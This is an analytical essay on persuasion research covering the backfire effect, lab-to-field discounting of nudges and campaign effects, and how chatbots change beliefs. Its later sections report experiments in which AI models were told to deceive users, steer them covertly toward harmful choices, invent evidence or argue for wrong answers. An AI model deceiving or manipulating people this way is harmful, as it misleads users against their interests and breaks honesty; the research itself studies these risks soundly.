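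Guess and Coppock found no backlash in any of the groups where theory predicts it. The death penalty is a good test because a famous 1979 study had reported that students on both sides became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. In their experiment, evidence against the death penalty made its supporters less supportive. Evidence in favour had no significant effect on its opponents and did not make them more opposed.

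Guess and Coppock caution that averages can't rule out backlash in individuals. If 80 people in a group of 100 move half a point towards the evidence and the other 20 move a full point away from it, the average still moves 0.2 points towards it.

### How unreliable questions produce apparent backfire

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Test–retest reliability measures how consistent they are by correlating their answers on two occasions. If the answers vary a lot, some people will appear to believe a false claim more after a correction, even when the correction reduced everyone's belief in it.

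Suppose that people rate a claim from 0 to 10, that the standard deviation is 3 on both occasions, and that a correction lowers every person's real belief by one point. The standard deviation of the change between the two ratings is

3 × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the question's reliability. With r = .5 this is 3 points. To end up at least two points higher, someone needs a random swing of three points upwards, which is one standard deviation, and about 16% of people will have one. With r = .9, the figure is only about 1%. The 16% look like a stubborn minority, but they are an artefact of the question. Without any correction, 25% would have risen by two points.

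Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this idea in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 true claims and 21 false ones. The false claims ranged from an important and familiar one about the gender pay gap to the obscure claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat. After each claim, one group learned whether it was true or false, with a short explanation and a reputable source, while the other group received no feedback. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later, which gave both kinds of backfire time to develop.

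In the first experiment, the share of people whose belief in a false claim rose by at least two points averaged 12.7% with corrections and 24.0% without them. In the second, the figures were 14.1% and 24.8%. (The paper seems to print this second pair the wrong way round, since its text describes the rate as higher without corrections.) No claim had a significantly higher rate in the corrected group. Without a comparison group, the increases after correction, found in about one answer in eight, would have looked like "backfire", even though such increases were nearly twice as common among people who saw no correction.

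The uncorrected group had read the false claims twice, so the illusory truth effect could have raised its belief and made the correction look more effective than it was. The group's belief did rise slightly (d = 0.22 and 0.25). Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, and belief was still much lower after correction (d = 1.18 and 1.16). These effect sizes are based on each person's average over 21 claims, which varies less than belief in a single claim, so the effect size for a single claim would be smaller.

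They then asked why the rate of apparent backfire varied between claims, from about 3% to 34%. Less reliable questions had higher rates, with correlations of −.61 and −.73 between reliability and backfire. The worldview theory found little support, since claims that were important or that people had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire.

The familiarity theory did better at first, because apparent backfire was more common for claims that seemed truer after repetition and, in the second experiment, for unfamiliar claims. Once the researchers controlled for reliability, novelty explained only an additional 7% or so of the variation in one experiment and none in the other. But people also give less consistent answers about unfamiliar claims, so with only 21 claims, the study can't fully separate novelty from unreliability.

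Unreliable answers would explain the 2010 result somewhat differently. Nyhan and Reifler compared people who had read the correction with others who hadn't, and random answers should affect both groups about equally. But unreliable answers also make the difference between two small groups vary more, so a few comparisons come out large by chance. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues fits this explanation. Half of the 72 measures it covered used a single question, but those measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfires. Studies have also found worldview backfire only in subgroups, and not always the same ones. Checking more subgroups makes a chance finding more likely.

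To show backfire, a study needs a group that saw no correction, several questions about the same belief, and a subgroup that the researchers named in advance. If a user defends a false claim more firmly after a chatbot corrects it, that isn't evidence of backfire, because nobody knows what the user would have said without the correction.

### What is left of the backfire effect

Corrections may still backfire in limited cases. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that they didn't recruit extreme conspiracy believers. They also didn't measure how closely a claim was tied to someone's identity or how threatening the correction felt, and they say backfire might depend on either. Corrections might also backfire by spreading a claim to people who had never heard it. One experiment found a small effect of this kind, but in general people who read corrections of unfamiliar claims believed the claims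 no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

These possibilities are worth testing, but researchers have not found an effect for any of them that other teams can reliably repeat. The evidence does not support either version of the claim that correcting people generally backfires.

Nyhan later worked with some of the sceptics on a study that found no backfire, and now agrees that the effect is extremely rare. Nyhan also argues that other people exaggerated the original finding. The 2010 paper said that corrections may fail and "can sometimes increase" misperceptions in the group most likely to hold them. Journalists turned this into a general rule that people ignore or twist any fact they dislike, and many readers took backfire to be the main reason false beliefs survive.

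False beliefs do survive. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A simpler explanation than the backfire effect is that corrections seldom reach the people who need them, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claims. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

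### Four things that look like backfire

People often say that a correction "backfired" when it merely disappointed. Suppose that an audience rates its belief in a false claim at 60 out of 100, and would have stayed at 60 without a correction. These invented figures show how backfire differs from four other outcomes:

| Outcome | Belief just after the correction | Belief two months later |
|---|---|---|
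| Backfire | 70 | 70 |
| Resistance | 58 | 58 |
| Continued influence | 25, but people still use the claim to explain events | 25, with the same problem |
| Fading | 25 | 50 |
| Reactance | 70 if the correction sounds like an order, 25 if it doesn't | Depends on whether the resentment lasts |

Resistance means that a correction has little or no effect on people who want the claim to be true. The evidence for it is mixed. In three of the five early experiments, corrections worked best on people whose politics they suited. But later studies often found that opposing political groups changed their beliefs by similar amounts, and experiments with chatbot dialogues suggest that even committed believers in conspiracy theories can change their minds. A correction will probably achieve less with a hostile audience, but it is still worth making. It also helps to separate facts from opinions, because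 people may accept that a politician's figure was wrong and still support the politician.

In the continued influence effect, people accept a correction but keep reasoning from the false claim. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment in which participants read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor shop, and later read that police no longer suspected them. Most participants remembered the retraction. Yet when asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some answered that they had been speaking an Aboriginal language, although the report never mentioned one.

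Continued influence is well supported for both political and non-political topics. In meta-analyses, corrections only partly undo the effect of misinformation, and publication bias may have made them look more effective than they are. The size of the effect is hard to give in percentage points because researchers usually measure it through the inferences people draw. Nyhan reports that corrections that offer another cause can improve accuracy. For example, a correction could say that a fire started in the wiring, rather than only that it did not start in the paint store.

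As a correction's effect fades, belief in the false claim rises back towards its old level. This is easy to mistake for backfire, in which belief rises above that level. After Barack Obama released a detailed birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to where it started. There is good evidence that corrections fade, though how quickly varies a lot. The corrections in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study still had a large effect after three weeks, perhaps because each came with an explanation and nobody was campaigning for the claims about Marmite. A single correction is unlikely to last if others keep repeating the claim, so it makes sense to repeat the correction too.

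Reactance is a response to pressure, and it can occur whether or not the facts are right. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory is that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they believe they have, they want to restore it. They may choose the forbidden option, value it more or turn against whoever applied the pressure. Guess and Coppock cite a 1944 study of an election campaign that had already reported something similar, "boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard.

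Reactance theory predicts that people will resist facts introduced with "you must stop believing this" but show little or no resistance to the same facts introduced with "here is what the records show". A fair test has to vary the wording and keep the evidence the same, but most backfire experiments varied whether people saw the evidence at all. Their failure to find backfire therefore doesn't refute the theory, though it suggests that an ordinary factual correction seldom provokes enough reactance to matter.

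The evidence that reactance makes persuasion fail is mixed. Reactance could explain why foot-in-the-door stops working when the same person asks again immediately. But if threats to freedom were a major obstacle, telling people they are free to refuse should reliably raise compliance, and the best studies of that technique found no clear effect. Someone correcting a falsehood can still easily avoid the risk of reactance by giving the evidence without telling people to believe it.

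## How to discount a laboratory result for real life

In the correction experiments, everyone in the treated group saw the correction, but in ordinary life few people who read a false story see the fact-check. If a correction lowers belief in a claim by 20 percentage points among its readers, and 3% of the story's audience reads it, belief across the whole audience falls by 0.6 points. Experiments also provide other conditions that are missing in ordinary life, so anyone predicting how well a technique will work in a campaign or on a website has to discount the published figure.

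### Why effects shrink

Part of the gap between laboratory and real-life results comes from publication bias, which inflates the published laboratory figure, rather than from the effect weakening outside the laboratory. An assessor who has already corrected for that bias shouldn't correct for it again.

The other causes do make the effect smaller. The most obvious is reduced attention. Survey participants have to watch the video, often with instructions to watch carefully, while the same video online competes with everything else on the screen.

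Most researchers also measure opinions within minutes, before any effect has had time to fade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a video and a chatbot that both argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, but five weeks later the increase was only about 5 points.

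An early or narrow measure can also count people who would have acted anyway. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large trials in which a Californian health provider texted patients about COVID-19 vaccination. In the first trial, reminders raised vaccinations at the provider's own sites by 2.8 points within four weeks. Counting vaccinations anywhere in California cut the gain to 1.0 points, and extending that count to eight weeks cut it to 0.05. The reminders had mostly changed where and when people got vaccinated. That can be useful in a pandemic, but it isn't the same as persuading people who weren't going to get vaccinated.

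The reminders also did less for patients who hadn't had a recent flu jab and so were probably less keen on vaccines to begin with. People who sign up for a study, or live where an organisation chose to try something first, are often easier to influence than the people a campaign most wants to reach.

Stakes are usually lower in experiments, because ticking a box has no consequences for the participant. *Field experiment in psychology* (Grzyb, 2020) cites a count in one leading journal, where about 70% of studies measured behaviour in 1976, but no more than 25% did in 1996 or 2006. In three leading journals, the share of studies run online rose from 3% in 2005 to half in 2015.

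Most experiments also present only one side of an argument, and they usually test a technique once, on people who aren't expecting it. Shoppers who have seen a countdown timer restart may ignore the next one, just as flattery works less well when the ulterior motive is obvious.

### Academic trials and government trials

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) offers the best direct comparison between nudges in academic journals and nudges in government use. It draws on the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, emails and forms for federal agencies and city governments. The units record every trial, so the data include the failures. Across 126 randomised trials with 23.5 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 17.3%. In 26 comparable trials from academic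 journals, the average gain was 8.7 points, from a baseline of 26.0%.

The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment compared with 10,006. A typical one could reliably detect a gain of about 6 points, but not a gain of 1 or 2. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result are a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. They calculate that the academic average would have been 3.9 points without that selection. Selective publication would then explain 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two averages, or about two thirds.

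That share is uncertain because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9, so it could plausibly be anything from just above zero to about 7.6. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos thought selective publication could account for the whole gap, but they lowered this to about 70% in the published version.

Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. In 28% of the academic nudges, somebody spoke to people in person, and those nudges gained nearly 15 points on average. Fewer than 1% of the government nudges worked that way, since an agency can't easily send a person to every household. When we compare similar nudges, without any correction for publication bias, the gap varies enormously:

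| Kind of nudge | Average gain, academic trials | Average gain, nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Sent by letter | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Sent by email | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Reminders and planning prompts | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Changes to how a choice is set out | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Social cues, such as what others do | 13.8 | 0.9 |

Letters had a slightly larger effect in the government trials than in the academic ones, though the academic figure comes from only four trials. The effect of social cues almost disappeared in the government trials.

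The academic average of 8.7 points is also too high. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the Data Colada bloggers traced the three largest effects to one Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee talked to customers about organic bananas. Telling them that organic bananas cost no more than other brands seemed to triple the organic share of banana sales, from 25% to 76%. But the researchers had compared those customers' purchases with the previous week's sales, not with those of a randomly assigned control group. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the 37 largest effects and dropped the faulty ones, which lowered the average to 6.4 points.

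A gain of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile. Rewording a letter that an agency was going to send anyway costs almost nothing, and 1.4% of a million recipients is 14,000 more people. The gain is disappointing only to someone who expected 8.7 points. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts, the median academic expected the government nudges to gain 4.0 points, while the median practitioner expected 1.95.

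### Votes

In an election, unlike in a laboratory study, opponents are trying to persuade the same people. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on whether mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements changed which candidate Americans supported. In general elections, contact in the last two months moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the people it contacts, and at most one in 175. They also ran nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing, in which voters certainly received the message, and found an average effect of zero.

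Contact earlier in the year looked more effective at first. In immediate measurements, one television campaign raised support by 5.4 points and one set of mailings raised it by 3.0 points. Neither effect was detectable when researchers measured again later.

Kalla and Broockman think that voters have heard both sides by election day, and that the party label on the ballot decides how most of them vote. Results from ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the options, fit this explanation. Contact moved those votes by 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average in primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but it is weaker support because its interval, −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero.

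These experiments measure the effect of one more letter or visit. They don't rule out that a candidate could gain many votes by dropping an unpopular policy.

Advertising has done no better in large trials. In the 2020 presidential election, an $8.9 million experiment with two million voters in five battleground states tested eight months of social media advertisements against Donald Trump. They had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though chance could explain the drop.

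Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by precinct and found that more than 1.1 million impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan and colleagues, 2024) reports three British trials aimed at groups with low registration. The advertisements reached many people and got a fair number of clicks and reactions, but didn't increase registrations.

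### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading a voter with an advertisement or a chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the figures from the 2026 journal version as $48 to $75 for a chatbot and $100 for traditional methods. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports a policy in a survey about a month later, and nobody measured votes.

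For the advertisement, the calculation starts with the 5-point gain that remained after five weeks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would survive if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, the researchers used the lowest answer, which leaves a gain of 0.05 points. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, so the cost is

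$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

The chatbot estimate uses the full 5 percentage points, without a discount, and the main expense was recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68 through advertisements on Meta's platforms, or $2.64 when they offered a $1 reward. On Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, a conversation cost $2.39. Dividing these figures by 0.05 gives costs of $74, $53 and $48 per person persuaded.

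The comparison therefore assumes that an advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and that a chatbot loses none. Other assumptions reverse the ranking:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341–$526 |

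Even using the researchers' figure for advertisements, a chatbot has to keep roughly half to three quarters of its effect in real life to be cheaper than advertising. It may well keep more of its effect than an advertisement does, because people typing replies are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people in the survey were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Of the 102 people who took up the $1 offer, 29 wrote only one message. Excluding those 29 raises the cost from $53 to about $74.

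Listeners are also hard to find. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, fewer than 1% wrote two or more messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain at most 5,500 supporters.

Newer models are more persuasive once somebody is listening. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2025 on the same immigration policy. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the larger effect lasted equally well, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third. Anyone who controlled a chatbot that people already consult every day would save more, because they wouldn't have to pay for listeners.

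### When real effects are larger

Some techniques work well outside the laboratory because they don't require people to do anything. A default enrols even people who never open the letter, so inattention makes it stronger. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their comparison, so their averages can't be used to estimate how well defaults work.

Repetition can also make up for a weak message. The savings from the home energy reports, for example, continued after the mailings stopped. Most experiments contact each participant only once. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them over many conversations, which is plausible, but their participants had only one conversation each.

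A campaign can also look for the people it is able to persuade. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on similar voters. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and experience. The method takes a lot of money and skill, and it only works in some elections.

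### A discount for door-in-the-face

From a 30% baseline, the pooled studies of door-in-the-face imply a gain of 13.5 points in the share of people who agree. Multiplying by the ratio between the government and academic trials gives

13.5 × 1.4/8.7 = 2.2

so the supermarket volunteer could expect about 32 people in a hundred to agree instead of 43 or 44. This is a useful shock to anyone planning around the published figure, but the same research offers several other ratios:

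| Basis for the discount | Gain that remains |
|---|---|
| Median gains (0.50 and 4.12 points) | 1.6 points |
| Average gains (1.4 and 8.7) | 2.2 |
| Average gains without the faulty studies (1.4 and 6.4) | 3.0 |
| Selective publication only (3.9 and 8.7) | 6.1 |
| Average gains in log odds (0.27 and 0.50) | 7.0 |

The discount is much smaller in log-odds because the government trials had lower baselines, and a one-point gain changes the odds more when few people would have acted anyway. No row in the table is obviously the correct one to use.

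The ratio also leaves out any shrinkage between the laboratory and the field, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded laboratory experiments and both of their averages come from field trials. That suggests a harsher discount. But most of the government nudges arrived by post or email, while the volunteer is standing in front of the shopper, which suggests a milder one.

Publication bias may be a smaller problem here as well. When Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment, the gain was 13 points, almost exactly the pooled figure. If publication bias hasn't inflated the estimate, the discount should cover only the rest of the gap, which reduces 13.5 points to 4.8 (13.5 × 1.4/3.9). But the replication was too imprecise to show whether the estimate is inflated.

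Even a correct average would be a poor guide to a single technique, because effects seem to vary widely. Replication Index reports that the models that put the average effect of nudges near zero also estimate a standard deviation of at least d = 0.3. If the average is d = 0.04 and effects are normally distributed, about one nudge in five would still raise a 30% baseline to 42% or more.

For the volunteer, 2 to 7 more people agreeing in every hundred seems a fair range. The estimate for people who actually put money in the tin starts from the 7.6-point gain in studies that counted actions, and the same two discounts reduce it to between 1 and 4 points.

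The baseline rate of agreement also needs checking, because it can vary widely with the setting. In Grzyb's study in Wrocław, two assistants said their money had been stolen and asked passers-by for a bus ticket or three zlotys. Near a church 78% of people helped, compared with 9% outside a discount supermarket. That gap is larger than almost any persuasion technique could produce, though only 32 people heard the request in each place, and different people pass a church and a supermarket.

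### What to ask before choosing a discount

- Has anyone tested the same technique in the field, through the same channel? A sound result of that kind is better than any discounted figure.
- Has somebody already corrected the estimate for publication bias? If so, most of the nudge-unit discount no longer applies.
- Did the researchers count promises or actions? A forecast of donations should start from donations.
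- How much of the real audience will notice the message?
- When does the outcome matter? An opinion measured after five minutes has to survive until polling day, but a shopper only has to reach the till.
- Would the same people have acted anyway, a little later or somewhere else?
- Who will argue the other side, and how soon?
- What does saying yes cost? Leaving a box ticked is easier than giving up an afternoon.
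- Were the participants as reluctant as the people the persuader needs to reach, and has the real audience met this tactic before?

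## Whether chatbots change beliefs through biases or through arguments

A chatbot can persuade people with good reasons, with invented ones, or with a confident manner that makes weak reasons sound strong. Opinion ratings rise in all three cases, so a rise alone doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated people. To find out what persuaded them, researchers have to vary what the chatbot does and measure how each change affects persuasion.

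### What a conversation adds

Suppose that a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a resident opposes the plan. A leaflet has to guess at the resident's objection. A chatbot can ask, learn that the worry is about nurses on night shifts, and explain that hospital staff will be exempt. That helps an honest argument, but a conversation also offers more ways to exploit biases:

| What a chatbot can do | Why it might work | What tests with AI have found |
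|---|---|---|
| Answer each objection | It supplies the reason a person was missing | Conversations beat fixed messages, but they also differ in other ways |
| Collect small agreements before the main point | Commitment | Conjecture, based on human requesters and online forms |
| Sound expert | Authority | Partly tested: very confident wording goes with more compliance |
| Agree with the user and flatter them | Liking | Researchers have recorded the behaviour, but its effect is conjecture |
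| Bring in another AI that comes to agree | Social proof | Tested, with no clear gain over having no companion |
| Go on without tiring | Repetition, or wearing people down | Influence shrank over ten questions; the effect of longer use is conjecture |

The best evidence that conversation helps persuade people comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three preregistered experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

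Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a rating scale, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A gain of 9 points doesn't mean that nine more people in every hundred agree. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to present far more material than a 200-word message. The comparison therefore can't show whether people were persuaded by the replies to their objections or just by the extra material.

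### Information against other strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied the model's instructions. They told it either just to be as persuasive as possible (the basic instruction) or to use a particular strategy, such as storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds), or deep canvassing (asking about people's own experiences and listening without judging). The instruction to give facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy moved opinions 1.4 points more than the basic instruction, while moral reframing and deep canvassing moved them less.

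The experiments tested several other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra opinion change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
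| Further training on 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |
| Personalisation, using information about the user | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them comes from how OpenAI trained the model afterwards. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Personalisation did little, but tailoring may still help, because even a chatbot with no information about a user in advance can respond to what the user types.

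The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was .77, but its plausible range is .09 to .99 because it compares only a handful of strategies. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would move people who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. These most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. If each claim added 0.3 points, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. This is consistent with the claims causing the extra persuasion but doesn't prove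 it, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. The instruction to use facts did make the models more persuasive, but it may also have made their replies longer or more confident.

### The cost in accuracy

The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% rated more true than false. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Picking the most persuasive replies from open models also lowered accuracy slightly. In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, and a user would see about seven false claims instead of one.

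The evidence doesn't settle whether the falsehoods helped persuade people. A model instructed to make information up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. They treat this as a sign that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause. But we would also expect this result if false claims persuade about as well as true ones because people can't tell them apart.

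### Voters and conspiracy believers

Thaddius's newsletter *When AI Persuades* summarises experiments by Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Conversations moved opposition voters by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the effect remained after a month. About one American participant in 25 said they would change their vote, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland. These participants had agreed to talk, and they reported their intentions, not how they actually voted. In the field trials of ordinary campaigning, the best guess was one vote won per 800 people contacted.

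The newsletter also reports that chatbots lost 78% of their persuasive effect when researchers told them not to use evidence. This test is a useful complement to tests that add evidence. However, a chatbot barred from citing evidence could also become vague or evasive, which would weaken any argument.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories ranging from faked moon landings to vaccine plots. Such theories look like a hard case for persuasion by facts, since believers have usually heard the official account and rejected it. Temple Law School's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) shares a reading list from Rand that presents these dialogues as further evidence that chatbots persuade through facts. Rand also co-authored the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the two projects' agreement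 is not fully independent. Because the dialogues argued for the truth, they can't show whether equally detailed falsehoods would have worked.

### Against paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. (Other papers cite an earlier version under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who tried to steer them to an answer randomly chosen to be right or wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Participants who chatted knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

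People working alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong. This rose to 37.6% when a paid human argued for the wrong answer, and to 44.9% when Claude did. Claude's deceptive arguments thus raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the humans' did. Claude also did better when arguing for the right answer, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4%, while humans raised it to 78.0%.

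In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders overall, though it was better at deceiving people. This comparison is weaker because it used the human persuaders from the first study.

Repeated attempts didn't make the chatbots more persuasive either. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to go along with Claude than with a human, but compliance with Claude fell by about a point with each further question. The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance barely changed among people who had done the same with a human. These analyses were exploratory, and few everyday users get such regular chances to discover that a chatbot is misleading them.

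Liu and colleagues analysed the wording to see why Claude was more persuasive. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14, but length didn't clearly explain compliance once the analysis included other features of the text. Words of total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", did help explain it, and statistically accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 points. This hints that sounding certain works as a cue, but the evidence is weak because the confident wording wasn't randomly assigned, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude while persuading fewer people.

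### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

A more direct test of tactics is to give them to one chatbot and not to another. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 233 people, who faced hypothetical choices about either money or emotional problems. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants and rated the options again. The first assistant was designed to help, the second was told to steer participants covertly towards a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt, charm and false urgency.

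In the money scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the hidden goal and 59.6% with the hidden goal plus tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal alone.) For emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%, in the same order.

The hidden goal clearly did harm, and the list of tactics seemed to add nothing. But the assistant with only a hidden goal was also instructed to influence people covertly, so it could have used guilt or urgency without the list. The experiment therefore tested whether a model needs a list of tactics to manipulate people, and it doesn't seem to. The experiment didn't compare manipulation by tactics with manipulation by argument.

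The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each making three choices, so the true difference between the two manipulative assistants could be 10 percentage points or more in either direction. The ratings suggest that the effect of adding tactics may depend on the topic. Compared with the helpful assistant, the assistant given tactics increased the hidden option's appeal more than the one given only the goal did for money (d = 0.68 against 0.48), but less for emotional problems (0.34 against 0.56).

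Tactics may also make people more likely to notice an assistant's hidden goal. In the money scenarios, 28.9% of people whose assistant had both a hidden goal and tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful.

### Invented evidence and invented experts

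Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the tactics more cleanly in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* They sorted 3,360 deceptive arguments written by AI models into eight strategies, then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new messages that each used only one. The 602 participants each read ten messages about subjects such as lab-grown meat and space tourism. One group read messages with all their facts intact and no deception, and another read messages that combined three strategies.

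Half of the messages opposed what the reader already thought, and among these only two strategies changed opinions significantly more than honest facts did. Inventing or cherry-picking evidence, such as a made-up statistic about counterfeit medicines, moved readers in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. Exploiting uncertainty, by keeping a claim vague and demanding that opponents disprove it, did so 57.3% of the time.

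The figure for invented expert endorsements was 39.7%. The researchers report no significant advantage over honest facts for these endorsements, emotional appeals or claims about what most people think. The weak result for authority is surprising, given how much more people believed a statement from a scientist than from a guru. But honest facts are a tougher comparison than a guru's statement, and a fake endorsement may add little to a message that already sounds well informed.

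Yeo and colleagues conclude that several deceptive strategies work best when used against people's existing opinions. Part of that pattern may come from the measurement. Someone who starts near one end of a seven-point scale has more room to move towards the middle than away from it, and random changes in answers will also tend to be towards the middle. The comparison with honest facts avoids this problem because both groups read messages that oppose their opinions.

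Ten other people thought aloud as they read the messages. Some accepted an argument while doubting its numbers. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the overall claim possible. In the main study, people who knew less about a topic changed their beliefs more.

These were single written messages, so they can't show what happens when a reader asks for a source. The researchers also deliberately chose topics that many people had no firm view on. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only true information persuades.

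### A companion that comes to agree

Asch needed a room full of actors to create social pressure, but software can supply a companion at almost no cost. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu played a fellow listener who was sceptical at first, then either was persuaded in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced.

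Among people who first had a friendly chat with their companion, Yuu, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu was not. The paper's title suggests that an agreeable companion adds to persuasion, but the results from a group with no companion complicate this. Compared with that group, a persuaded Yuu raised attitude change by about 0.27 points after a friendly chat and lowered it by about 0.16 without one, though neither difference was statistically significant. After a friendly chat, an unpersuaded Yuu lowered attitude change by 0.36 points, a statistically significant difference.

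The clearest finding is that a dissenter weakens persuasion, much as two teachers who refused to continue reduced obedience in Milgram's laboratory. The friendly chat increased attitude change when Yuu came to agree, which is some evidence that liking makes people easier to persuade.

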